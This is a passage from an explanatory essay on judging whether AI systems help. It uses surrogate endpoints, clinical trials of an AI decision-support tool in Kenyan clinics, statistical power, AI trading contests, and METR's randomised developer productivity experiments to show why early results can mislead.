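Researchers who cannot wait for an outcome often measure a *surrogate*, an earlier result that they expect to predict it. A cancer trial might count the patients whose tumours shrink within three months, because counting deaths would take years. Much of the evidence about AI consists of surrogates, including the number of cancers that screening found in the MASAI trial and the tests that a program passes before anyone uses it. The premise that results arrive in time would hold if researchers had good surrogates, but a bad surrogate can make a harmful treatment look like a success.

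### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would save lives. To test this, investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first gave each patient one of three drugs and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the irregular beats became rarer. They did in about three-quarters of the first 2,309 patients. The investigators then randomly assigned only these patients, in whom the drugs had already worked by the early measure, to a drug or a placebo.

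In 1989 the investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to the final figures in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of the treated patients and 95% of those on a placebo were alive after a year. More of the treated patients had also suffered a cardiac arrest or died from an irregular heartbeat, the outcomes the drugs were meant to prevent.

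A doctor without a control group could easily have missed this, because more than nine in ten of the treated patients were still alive after ten months and the drugs had visibly improved their heart traces.

Irregular beats did have a link to death, and one likely explanation is that a badly damaged heart causes both, so suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. The drugs also caused some harm that a count of mild irregular beats could not reveal.

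### The Prentice criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under it, a measurement is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to capture every way in which the treatments affect the outcome differently.

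Suppose the outcome is death. Let λ be the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive, x the treatment, and S(t) the history of a patient's surrogate measurements up to that time. The Prentice criterion is

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

In words, once a patient's surrogate measurements are known, knowing the treatment adds no information about the risk of death. Prentice also requires the measurements to give some information about that risk, so λ(t | S(t)) must differ from λ(t).

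The heart drugs did not meet the criterion. If they had, and fewer irregular beats meant a lower risk, the treated patients would have died less often than the others. They died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

Correlation is a much weaker requirement. Suppose that 4% of cancer patients die if their tumour shrinks and 10% die if it doesn't. An old drug shrinks half of all tumours, so 7% of its patients die. A new drug shrinks three-quarters of them, which would reduce deaths to 5.5% if it had no other effect. But the new drug is also toxic and adds three percentage points to every patient's risk, so 8.5% of its patients die. Tumour shrinkage still correlates with survival, because under either drug, patients whose tumours shrink are six percentage points less likely to die than the others. Yet a doctor who relies on tumour shrinkage will choose the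 drug with the higher death rate. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

Whether a measurement is a good surrogate therefore depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

Prentice also considers whether diagnoses of advanced breast cancer could substitute for deaths in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with one had the same risk however they had been screened. These requirements conflict. The number of cancers found at screening, which rose in MASAI, is an even weaker substitute. If AI finds more harmless cancers, a diagnosis made with AI means a lower risk of death than one made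 without it.

### Combining several early measurements

One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, but several together might. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) give the example of a school programme that raises later wages by improving pupils' maths, language and social skills. A maths test alone would miss most of the benefit.

Their method needs two sets of data. The first consists of past records that include early measurements S, background characteristics X such as age, and the final outcome Y. Researchers use these records to estimate the average outcome for people with given measurements and characteristics:

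μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The second set of data comes from a new experiment that has only early measurements so far. Researchers calculate the index for each participant and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose that, in past records, each extra point in maths was associated with $40 more in yearly earnings and each extra point in reading with $30 more. A programme that raised maths scores by five points and reading scores by two would have a predicted effect on earnings of 5 × $40 + 2 × $30 = $260 a year.

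The prediction is right if three assumptions hold:

- The experiment compares like with like, which randomisation ensures.
- The early measurements together meet the Prentice criterion.
- The early measurements predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the past records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two sets of data are not enough to determine whether these assumptions are true, but in some cases they can put a limit on the prediction's error. If comparability holds and the treatment changes the final result by at most c through routes that bypass the early measurements, the prediction is wrong by at most c. Researchers have to get c from knowledge outside the two sets of data.

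Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In a randomised trial of 5,445 welfare recipients in Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. Using only the first eighteen months of data from Riverside, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. The benefit faded over time, so if they had assumed that the early gain would last, they would have estimated 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure.

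Eighteen months of data were enough for the index to predict the long-term result, but with three months it predicted a gain of only 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could tell how much data was enough because they already had nine years of results. They therefore propose a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers don't have to guess.

### When a new system breaks the link

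Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how comparability can fail. Suppose a company's past adverts were informative, so people who clicked on them were often interested in the product and went on to buy it. The company would then expect a new advert with many clicks to sell well. But if the new advert is clickbait, people will click without wanting the product. Also measuring how long they stay on the website would reduce the error.

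An AI system could break the link between an early measurement and the final result in the same way. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients recover faster when their doctor's notes are thorough, perhaps because careful doctors write good notes and examine patients properly. If an AI system then helps careless doctors write thorough notes, an index based on these records will predict faster recoveries even if the examinations are no better. Such confounding can mislead even when a treatment has no side effects. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring it leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects.

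Online companies have the most experience with surrogates, because the large ones run thousands of short experiments a year and care about effects that take months to appear. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results at 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching, the predictions identified only 79% in one analysis and 65% in another. Overall agreement can be high simply because many changes have no detectable effect at either date.

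*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that early effects rarely point in the wrong direction, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor of the measure a company cares about than its early value. The job-training programme fits the first point, since its early gain was far too large but had the right sign. The exceptions often involve quality. For example, Facebook removed some of its safeguards against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years.

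The experts also agreed that a surrogate index generally works only for experiments like those used to build it. They considered early measurements less reliable for new products and radical changes. Even a large archive of long experiments may be a poor guide, because companies usually stop experiments that start badly and so have little evidence about whether early harm lasts. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment.

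An early measurement is therefore most useful for comparing an AI system with a slightly better version of itself. It becomes less useful the more a superhuman system's methods differ from human ones, because records of human practice are then a weaker guide to what the system's early results mean.

### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

Benchmark scores are surrogates too when people use them to predict how much an AI system will help. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025) observe that language models now often outperform doctors on medical benchmarks but have not yet produced measurable benefits for patients. They studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. While the officer types notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks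 them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a serious concern, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

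Patients' own reports did not clearly improve. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, and its authors included several OpenAI employees and Penda staff.

The doctors' ratings were also unreliable. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If errors are that common but only about 4% of patients feel no better after a week, most of the errors cannot have much short-term effect on how patients feel.

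Patients' behaviour could also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), so treating fewer visits to other clinics as a sign of better care would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed.

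### What happened to the patients

A larger test of patient outcomes followed at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again rated the AI group's work more highly. The AI group's odds of a better rating were 1.74 times the other group's for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan.

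The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

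The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. Random assignment of clinicians did not spread the patients evenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
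| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

AI reduces failures at both clinics, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. The adjusted analysis largely avoids this problem by accounting for each clinic's usual failure rate. It also keeps a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the result.

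The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't show that the tool helped, because the interval includes 1. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The outcome also depended on expert judgment. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family doctors reviewed each reported event to decide whether it was a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. A third doctor settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know which group each patient was in, and they could consider what had happened since the visit, an advantage over anyone who read only the notes. But they still had to judge whether a diagnosis had been missed. Deaths and hospital admissions require less judgment, but they affected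 only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group.

### Why better ratings did not bring a clear benefit

The trial was certainly too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted interval makes an effect that large unlikely, but it is consistent with anything from a substantial fall to a slight rise in failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). Another investigator, Alastair Denniston, points out that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). Even much better decisions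 may therefore have little effect on the results.

The experts may also have overvalued the improvement. They rated what clinicians wrote, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. Fuller notes might earn better ratings even if the patient receives the same care. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the one for high blood pressure covered more than 5,500 adults. This is some evidence that the notes improved more than the care did.

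Fourteen days may have been too short to capture some of the tool's benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold until AI Consult suggested checking his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and if the cold had cleared up, he might have counted as a success two weeks later. A longer trial would capture more cases like this. However, treating high blood pressure is one obvious source of delayed benefit, and clinicians with the tool did not diagnose it more often (4.7% of adults, versus 5.5% without it).

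Clinicians also ignored some of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The 2025 study suggests that this matters. In its first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reduction reached 13% after Penda improved the tool, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left serious alerts unresolved. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so its results show what happened when clinicians used the tool as they normally would, not what would have happened if they had always followed it.

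These explanations are compatible, and the Kenya trial cannot determine how much each contributed. Its expert ratings may still turn out to be a good surrogate, whereas the deaths in the heart-drug trial clearly showed that the early measurement had misled doctors.

Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed. Researchers could then check whether highly rated visits led to fewer failures. To apply the Prentice criterion, they would also check whether having AI Consult still affected the failure rate among visits with the same rating. But at the trial's overall failure rate, 2,000 visits would include only about 42 failures, which is probably too few to answer either question.

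## Telling skill from luck

The fourth premise is that there are enough results to separate skill from luck. The number needed is often far larger than people expect, partly because a single vivid result can seem conclusive. A few dozen treatment failures, for example, reveal little about skill, because chance plays a large part in whether any one patient recovers.

### Good decisions with bad results

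Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

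The operation was a good bet. If survivors gain five years and the others lose ten, the average gain is 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8 years, before counting the relief from pain. Eight in every hundred doctors who make this decision will still lose the patient, even though they decided as well as the other 92.

Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. In other experiments, people rated gambles more highly when the option the gambler had turned down went badly. The people Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count. The first experiment was very small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it appeared even among people who said the outcome should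 not matter.

This *outcome bias* is a mistake only because the students knew everything the doctor knew. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence when the decision-maker may have had information that the judge lacks. People judging a superhuman system are usually in that position, so they can reasonably consider its results. But a single result is weak evidence. Suppose a hospital thinks a new surgical robot is equally likely to be a good one, with a 4% death rate, or a poor one, with an 8% death rate. The chance that the robot is good rises from 50% to 51% if the first patient survives, and falls to 33% if the first patient dies.

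### How many patients a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare two groups whose true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate, (1.96 + 0.84)². The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. The difference between the rates is squared, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

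In the Kenya trial, about 0.4% of patients in the control group died or went into hospital, compared with 0.3% in the AI group. If those were the true rates, the formula would give a required sample of 7.85 × (0.003984 + 0.002991) / 0.001², or about 55,000 people per group. The trial had about 4,700 per group, which gave it only about a 13% chance of detecting the difference. A fall from 40% to 30% is the same proportional improvement, but about 350 people per group would be enough to detect it.

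Even 55,000 is too low, because the trial randomised clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the *design effect*. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. The same multiplier would bring the total to about 164,000 patients. To recruit them in the same twelve weeks, with as many patients per clinician, the trial would have needed about seventeen times as many clinicians.

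The trial's sponsor hired two outside academics to work out how much larger the trial would have to be. Their simulations indicated that it would need more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend it. That figure and the 139,000 that Mateen later gave are both consistent with the formula, because the required number depends heavily on the assumed benefit and the amount of clustering.

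### How long a trader needs

Traders get results every day, but markets move so much that even a long record may prove little about skill. Investors measure returns relative to their variability with the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A fund that beats the safe investment by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

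After T years, luck will typically have moved the fund's average return by about 10/√T points. The *t-statistic* divides the average by this typical amount of luck, so

t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √T

By the usual standard, a record is statistically significant when its t-statistic reaches about 1.96. A fund with an observed ratio of 0.5 needs (1.96 / 0.5)² years, or about 15, to reach that. But a fund whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of passing after 15 years, because its luck may have been worse than average. It needs about 31 years to have an 80% chance.

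Making more independent bets shortens the wait. The football adviser who gets 60% of daily even-money bets right has a yearly ratio of about 3.9, and would reach the threshold in about three months. Checking the account every hour doesn't help, because it improves the estimate of how much the returns vary but adds almost nothing to the estimate of their long-run average, which depends on where the account started and finished.

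The formula assumes that returns in different periods are independent and that the trader's skill and risk stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI system whose developer replaces it twice a year.

### Contests between AI traders

Several groups have given AI models real money and published the results. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, from the American AI laboratory Nof1. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes its first season, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade contracts on cryptocurrency prices. The models had the same instructions and market data but no news, and they could borrow to enlarge their bets.

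The season lasted 17 days in autumn 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%.

A second round, called season 1.5, gave eight models four accounts each to trade contracts tied to US technology shares, with different instructions for each account. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the 32 together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 made the largest gain, 34.6%, in the account where it could see how its rivals were doing. Across its four accounts, it gained 12.1%.

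*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer contest on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. All six models lost money. The last column of the table uses the formula for t to give the yearly Sharpe ratio a single account would need for its profit to be statistically significant by the end.

| Contest | Length | Accounts | Returns | Sharpe ratio needed |
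|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 17 days | 6 | −62.7% to +22.3% | 9 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | About 2 weeks | 32 | 6 accounts in profit | 10 |
| Prediction Arena (Kalshi) | 57 days | 6 | −30.8% to −16.0% | 5 |

A ratio of 2 would be excellent for a professional trader, so only an exceptionally good trader could have demonstrated skill in these contests. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) tested the first season another way, by comparing the models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and frequency. Midway through the season, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, but about 10% of the random runs did as well as the better of the two. By the end, none of the models looked better than random trading.

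Counting every decision separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nof1's system queried each model every two or three minutes, or roughly 10,000 times in the season. In one example, Claude held the same bitcoin position through 443 consecutive queries, which amount to one bet for the purpose of judging its skill.

Judging from the published figures, the two models in last place after the first 34 days of Prediction Arena lost the least over the remaining 23 days, about 5% and 7%, while the early leader lost about 16%. The two models still finished last because the final balances include their early losses, which makes the ranking look more stable than the models' performance was.

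Results also depended heavily on the exchange. For four weeks the same six models also traded on Polymarket, a similar exchange where they could search for their own markets. They lost an average of 1.1% there, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or the prices there were more favourable.

The models' own behaviour also varies by chance. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that when AI traders decide each purchase directly, the same model's Sharpe ratio can range from −1 to 2 in repeated runs on identical market data. Nof1 found that trivial changes to the instructions could alter a model's behaviour considerably, and warned before the first season ended that early success might be luck. Its second season, which had not begun by late November 2026, is supposed to last longer and include simple strategies, such as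 buying and holding, for comparison.

The contests do offer reasonable evidence that the models of 2025 and early 2026 traded badly without help. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests, and the median model made money in only two. Frequent trading also runs up fees, whether or not the trader is lucky. The contests are better evidence of the models' habits than of their skill. In the first season, Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43, while Claude hardly ever bet on a price falling. These results don't support ranking the models by ability, and today's models are much newer.

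### How trying many systems creates false winners

In each of Flat Circle's 11 contests, at least one model made money. This is much weaker evidence of skill than it may seem, because each contest had several models that could have made money by luck. If one random trader has a 10% chance of matching Alpha Arena's midseason leader, the chance that at least one of six will do so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. That chance would be somewhat lower if the six tended to win and lose together.

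The same happens when a company tests many systems and announces the best. If it tests 20 useless systems separately and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. If 100 traders with no skill trade independently for a year, the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. A customer who sees only that trader's record can't know about the other 99. Choosing when to stop can also create a false winner. If Alpha Arena's first season had ended on 27 October, two models would have finished with more than twice their starting money.

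Investors have had this problem with human fund managers for much longer. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied American share funds from 1984 to 2006. They adjusted each fund's returns so that its average advantage over its benchmark was zero, then simulated 10,000 alternative histories by drawing months at random. The simulations showed how good the luckiest funds and how bad the unluckiest would look if no manager had any skill. Few of the real funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the costs back, they found signs of skill among the best funds and of incompetence among the worst.

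One method compares the winner's result with the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce among everyone who took part. It needs a record of all participants, including those who failed. A cruder correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of systems tested. With 20 systems, each needs a t-statistic of about 3.0 instead of 1.96, so a system with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 37 years of results instead of 15.

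It is usually easier to test the winner again on new results. A system that won by luck will tend to fall back, while a good one will keep much of its lead. Even repeating the same test can show that a score was lucky. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in a single run on a set of questions about trading programs, but averaged 64.3% over ten runs.

Selection can also hide real skill. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, predicts in ThinkAdvisor that when AI trading strategies start to work, the public won't hear about it for a while. Anyone with a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it private, so public contests may underrepresent the best systems.

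### Comparing two superhuman systems

Showing that a system beats people can be easy if its lead is large. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of cancers and system A misses 2%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, about 135 cancers read by each would be enough to show the difference. Suppose system B misses 1.5%. Showing that B is better than A would take about 10,800 cancers for each system, or 80 times as many. As systems improve, they make fewer errors to count, and the gaps between them tend to shrink.

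A *paired comparison* gives both systems the same cases. They will often fail on the same difficult scans, and only the scans where one succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. If A alone misses 0.7% of the cancers and B alone misses 0.2%, they disagree on 0.9%. Both systems read every cancer, so the study needs about 7.85 × 0.009 / 0.005², or 2,800 cancers, instead of 21,600. Pairing works for scans and forecasts but not for treatments, because a patient who has had one operation can't go back and have the other.

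Developers can also run many copies of an AI system, which they can't do with a fund manager. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated business ten times. It then repeatedly split the runs into two halves and ranked the models in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.90, and the same three models led in 98.7% of the splits. These results are strong evidence about which models do best in this simulated market, though every run used the same starting conditions.

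In a real market, copies help much less, because the same events affect them all. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days, all using the same AI model with settings chosen by their users. They showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. If the correlation between any two accounts' returns were only 0.1, the design effect would be 351, and all the accounts together would provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. To learn more about the model, the researchers would need more weeks of trading, or markets that don't move together.

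For forecasts, it also helps to score probabilities instead of counting wins. If one system gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 95%, both get the same score from counting wins when the event happens. Profit can be even more misleading. Someone who pays 95 cents each for contracts that have a 94% chance of paying a dollar loses an average of one cent per contract, but has a 54% chance of winning all of the first ten bets.

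Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, combine probability scores with a paired comparison. They subtract a forecaster's Brier score from the market's on the same questions, so a positive result means the forecaster did better. If the market price is b, the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the variance of this difference on one question is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

A forecaster that copies the market gets the same score as the market, so comparing the two can't show whether it has skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many predictions it takes to detect an advantage, with 80% power, when forecasts typically differ from the market by 15 percentage points on questions that could go either way. An average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, 0.01 takes about 1,400, and 0.005 takes nearly 5,600. The researchers also simulated three forecasters that were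 better than the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none had a statistically significant lead after 350 predictions.

These methods make the fourth premise realistic for systems that read scans or forecast events, where thousands of separate results can be collected. They help little with rare harms in medicine or slow investments, and not at all with the government deciding about its dam. Even if it consulted a thousand copies of its adviser, it would see only one result, because they would all be advising on the same valley.

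## Crediting a result to the AI system

The fifth premise is that people can credit results to the AI system. A system with thousands of good results deserves no credit for them if they would have happened without it. A hospital, for example, would have to separate the effect of the AI's advice from the doctors' skill, the patients' general health and everything else that affects recovery.

### The outcome that nobody sees

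Statisticians define an effect as the difference between two *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be what happens to a patient if the doctor uses the AI system, and Y(0) what happens to the same patient if the doctor doesn't. The system's effect on that patient is

Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose recovery counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The system's effect on a patient is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. The effect is 1 if the patient recovers only with the system, 0 if the outcome is the same either way, and −1 if the patient recovers only without it. But the doctor either uses the system or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

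The effect also depends on what would have happened without the AI system. Correct advice from a chatbot may save someone who has no doctor but make no difference to someone whose doctor would have said the same.

Researchers can't observe an AI system's effect on one patient, but a randomised trial lets them estimate its average effect on many. Without random assignment, doctors' choices about when to use a system can make a good one look bad.

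### How a better system gets worse results

Suppose a hospital has two AI systems that recommend treatments. Severely ill patients recover 60% of the time with system A and 50% with system B. Mildly ill patients recover 95% of the time with system A and 90% with system B. System A is better for both groups, and the doctors suspect this, so they use it mainly for severe cases.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Recovered | Would have recovered with the other system |
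|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated with A | 800 | 200 | 670 (67%) | 580 (58%) |
| Patients treated with B | 200 | 800 | 820 (82%) | 880 (88%) |

The hospital's records contain everything except the last column. Going by the records, A's recovery rate is 15 percentage points worse than B's. In fact A raised the recovery rate of its own patients by 9 points, from 58% to 67%. But those patients were so much sicker that even with B they would have done 24 points worse than the patients B actually had. The raw gap adds the two together:

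67 − 82 = (67 − 58) + (58 − 82) = 9 − 24 = −15

The first bracket is the effect of using A on the patients who got it, and the second is confounding.

If the hospital recorded how ill each patient was, researchers can compare severe cases with severe cases and find that A is better. They can't do this if the doctors judged by how a patient looked and didn't write it down. This mistake probably affects the strongest systems most, because people tend to save their hardest problems for the system they trust most.

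### Two experiments with programmers

Random assignment should prevent mistakes in crediting a result to an AI system. In early 2025, METR used it to test whether AI made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, so they misjudged how long their work would have taken without it by about 40 percentage points.

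METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. The experiment included 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these figures suggest a modest gain, which could be due to chance.

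Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

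Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The true average saving is 35%. If the developer submits only the tasks with the 10% saving to an experiment, it will find a saving of 10% even if it is perfectly randomised, because it leaves out the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

Other problems made the comparison itself less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they complete without it will be unusually quick, which makes AI look less useful. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they did other work while an AI agent worked on it.

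METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, and the reasons developers gave for staying away support that, though they are much weaker evidence of its size. An outside analyst, TFD (2026), reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an average speed-up of 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave about 20%. TFD does not present this as a best guess, and it may well be too low. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, and the experiment does not show how many such tasks the developers held back.

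### When nobody works without AI

METR's trouble with recruitment is likely to spread to other fields. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the comparison group will shrink. Those who remain in it are unusual, perhaps because they distrust AI or do work it can't help with.

Even people who agree to give up AI for a while may not work the way they did before they had it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking Ubers. After several years, the group working without AI might be badly out of practice, and the experiment would then overstate how much AI had added. AI can also affect the comparison group indirectly, for instance when a developer who isn't allowed to use it has to work on code it wrote.

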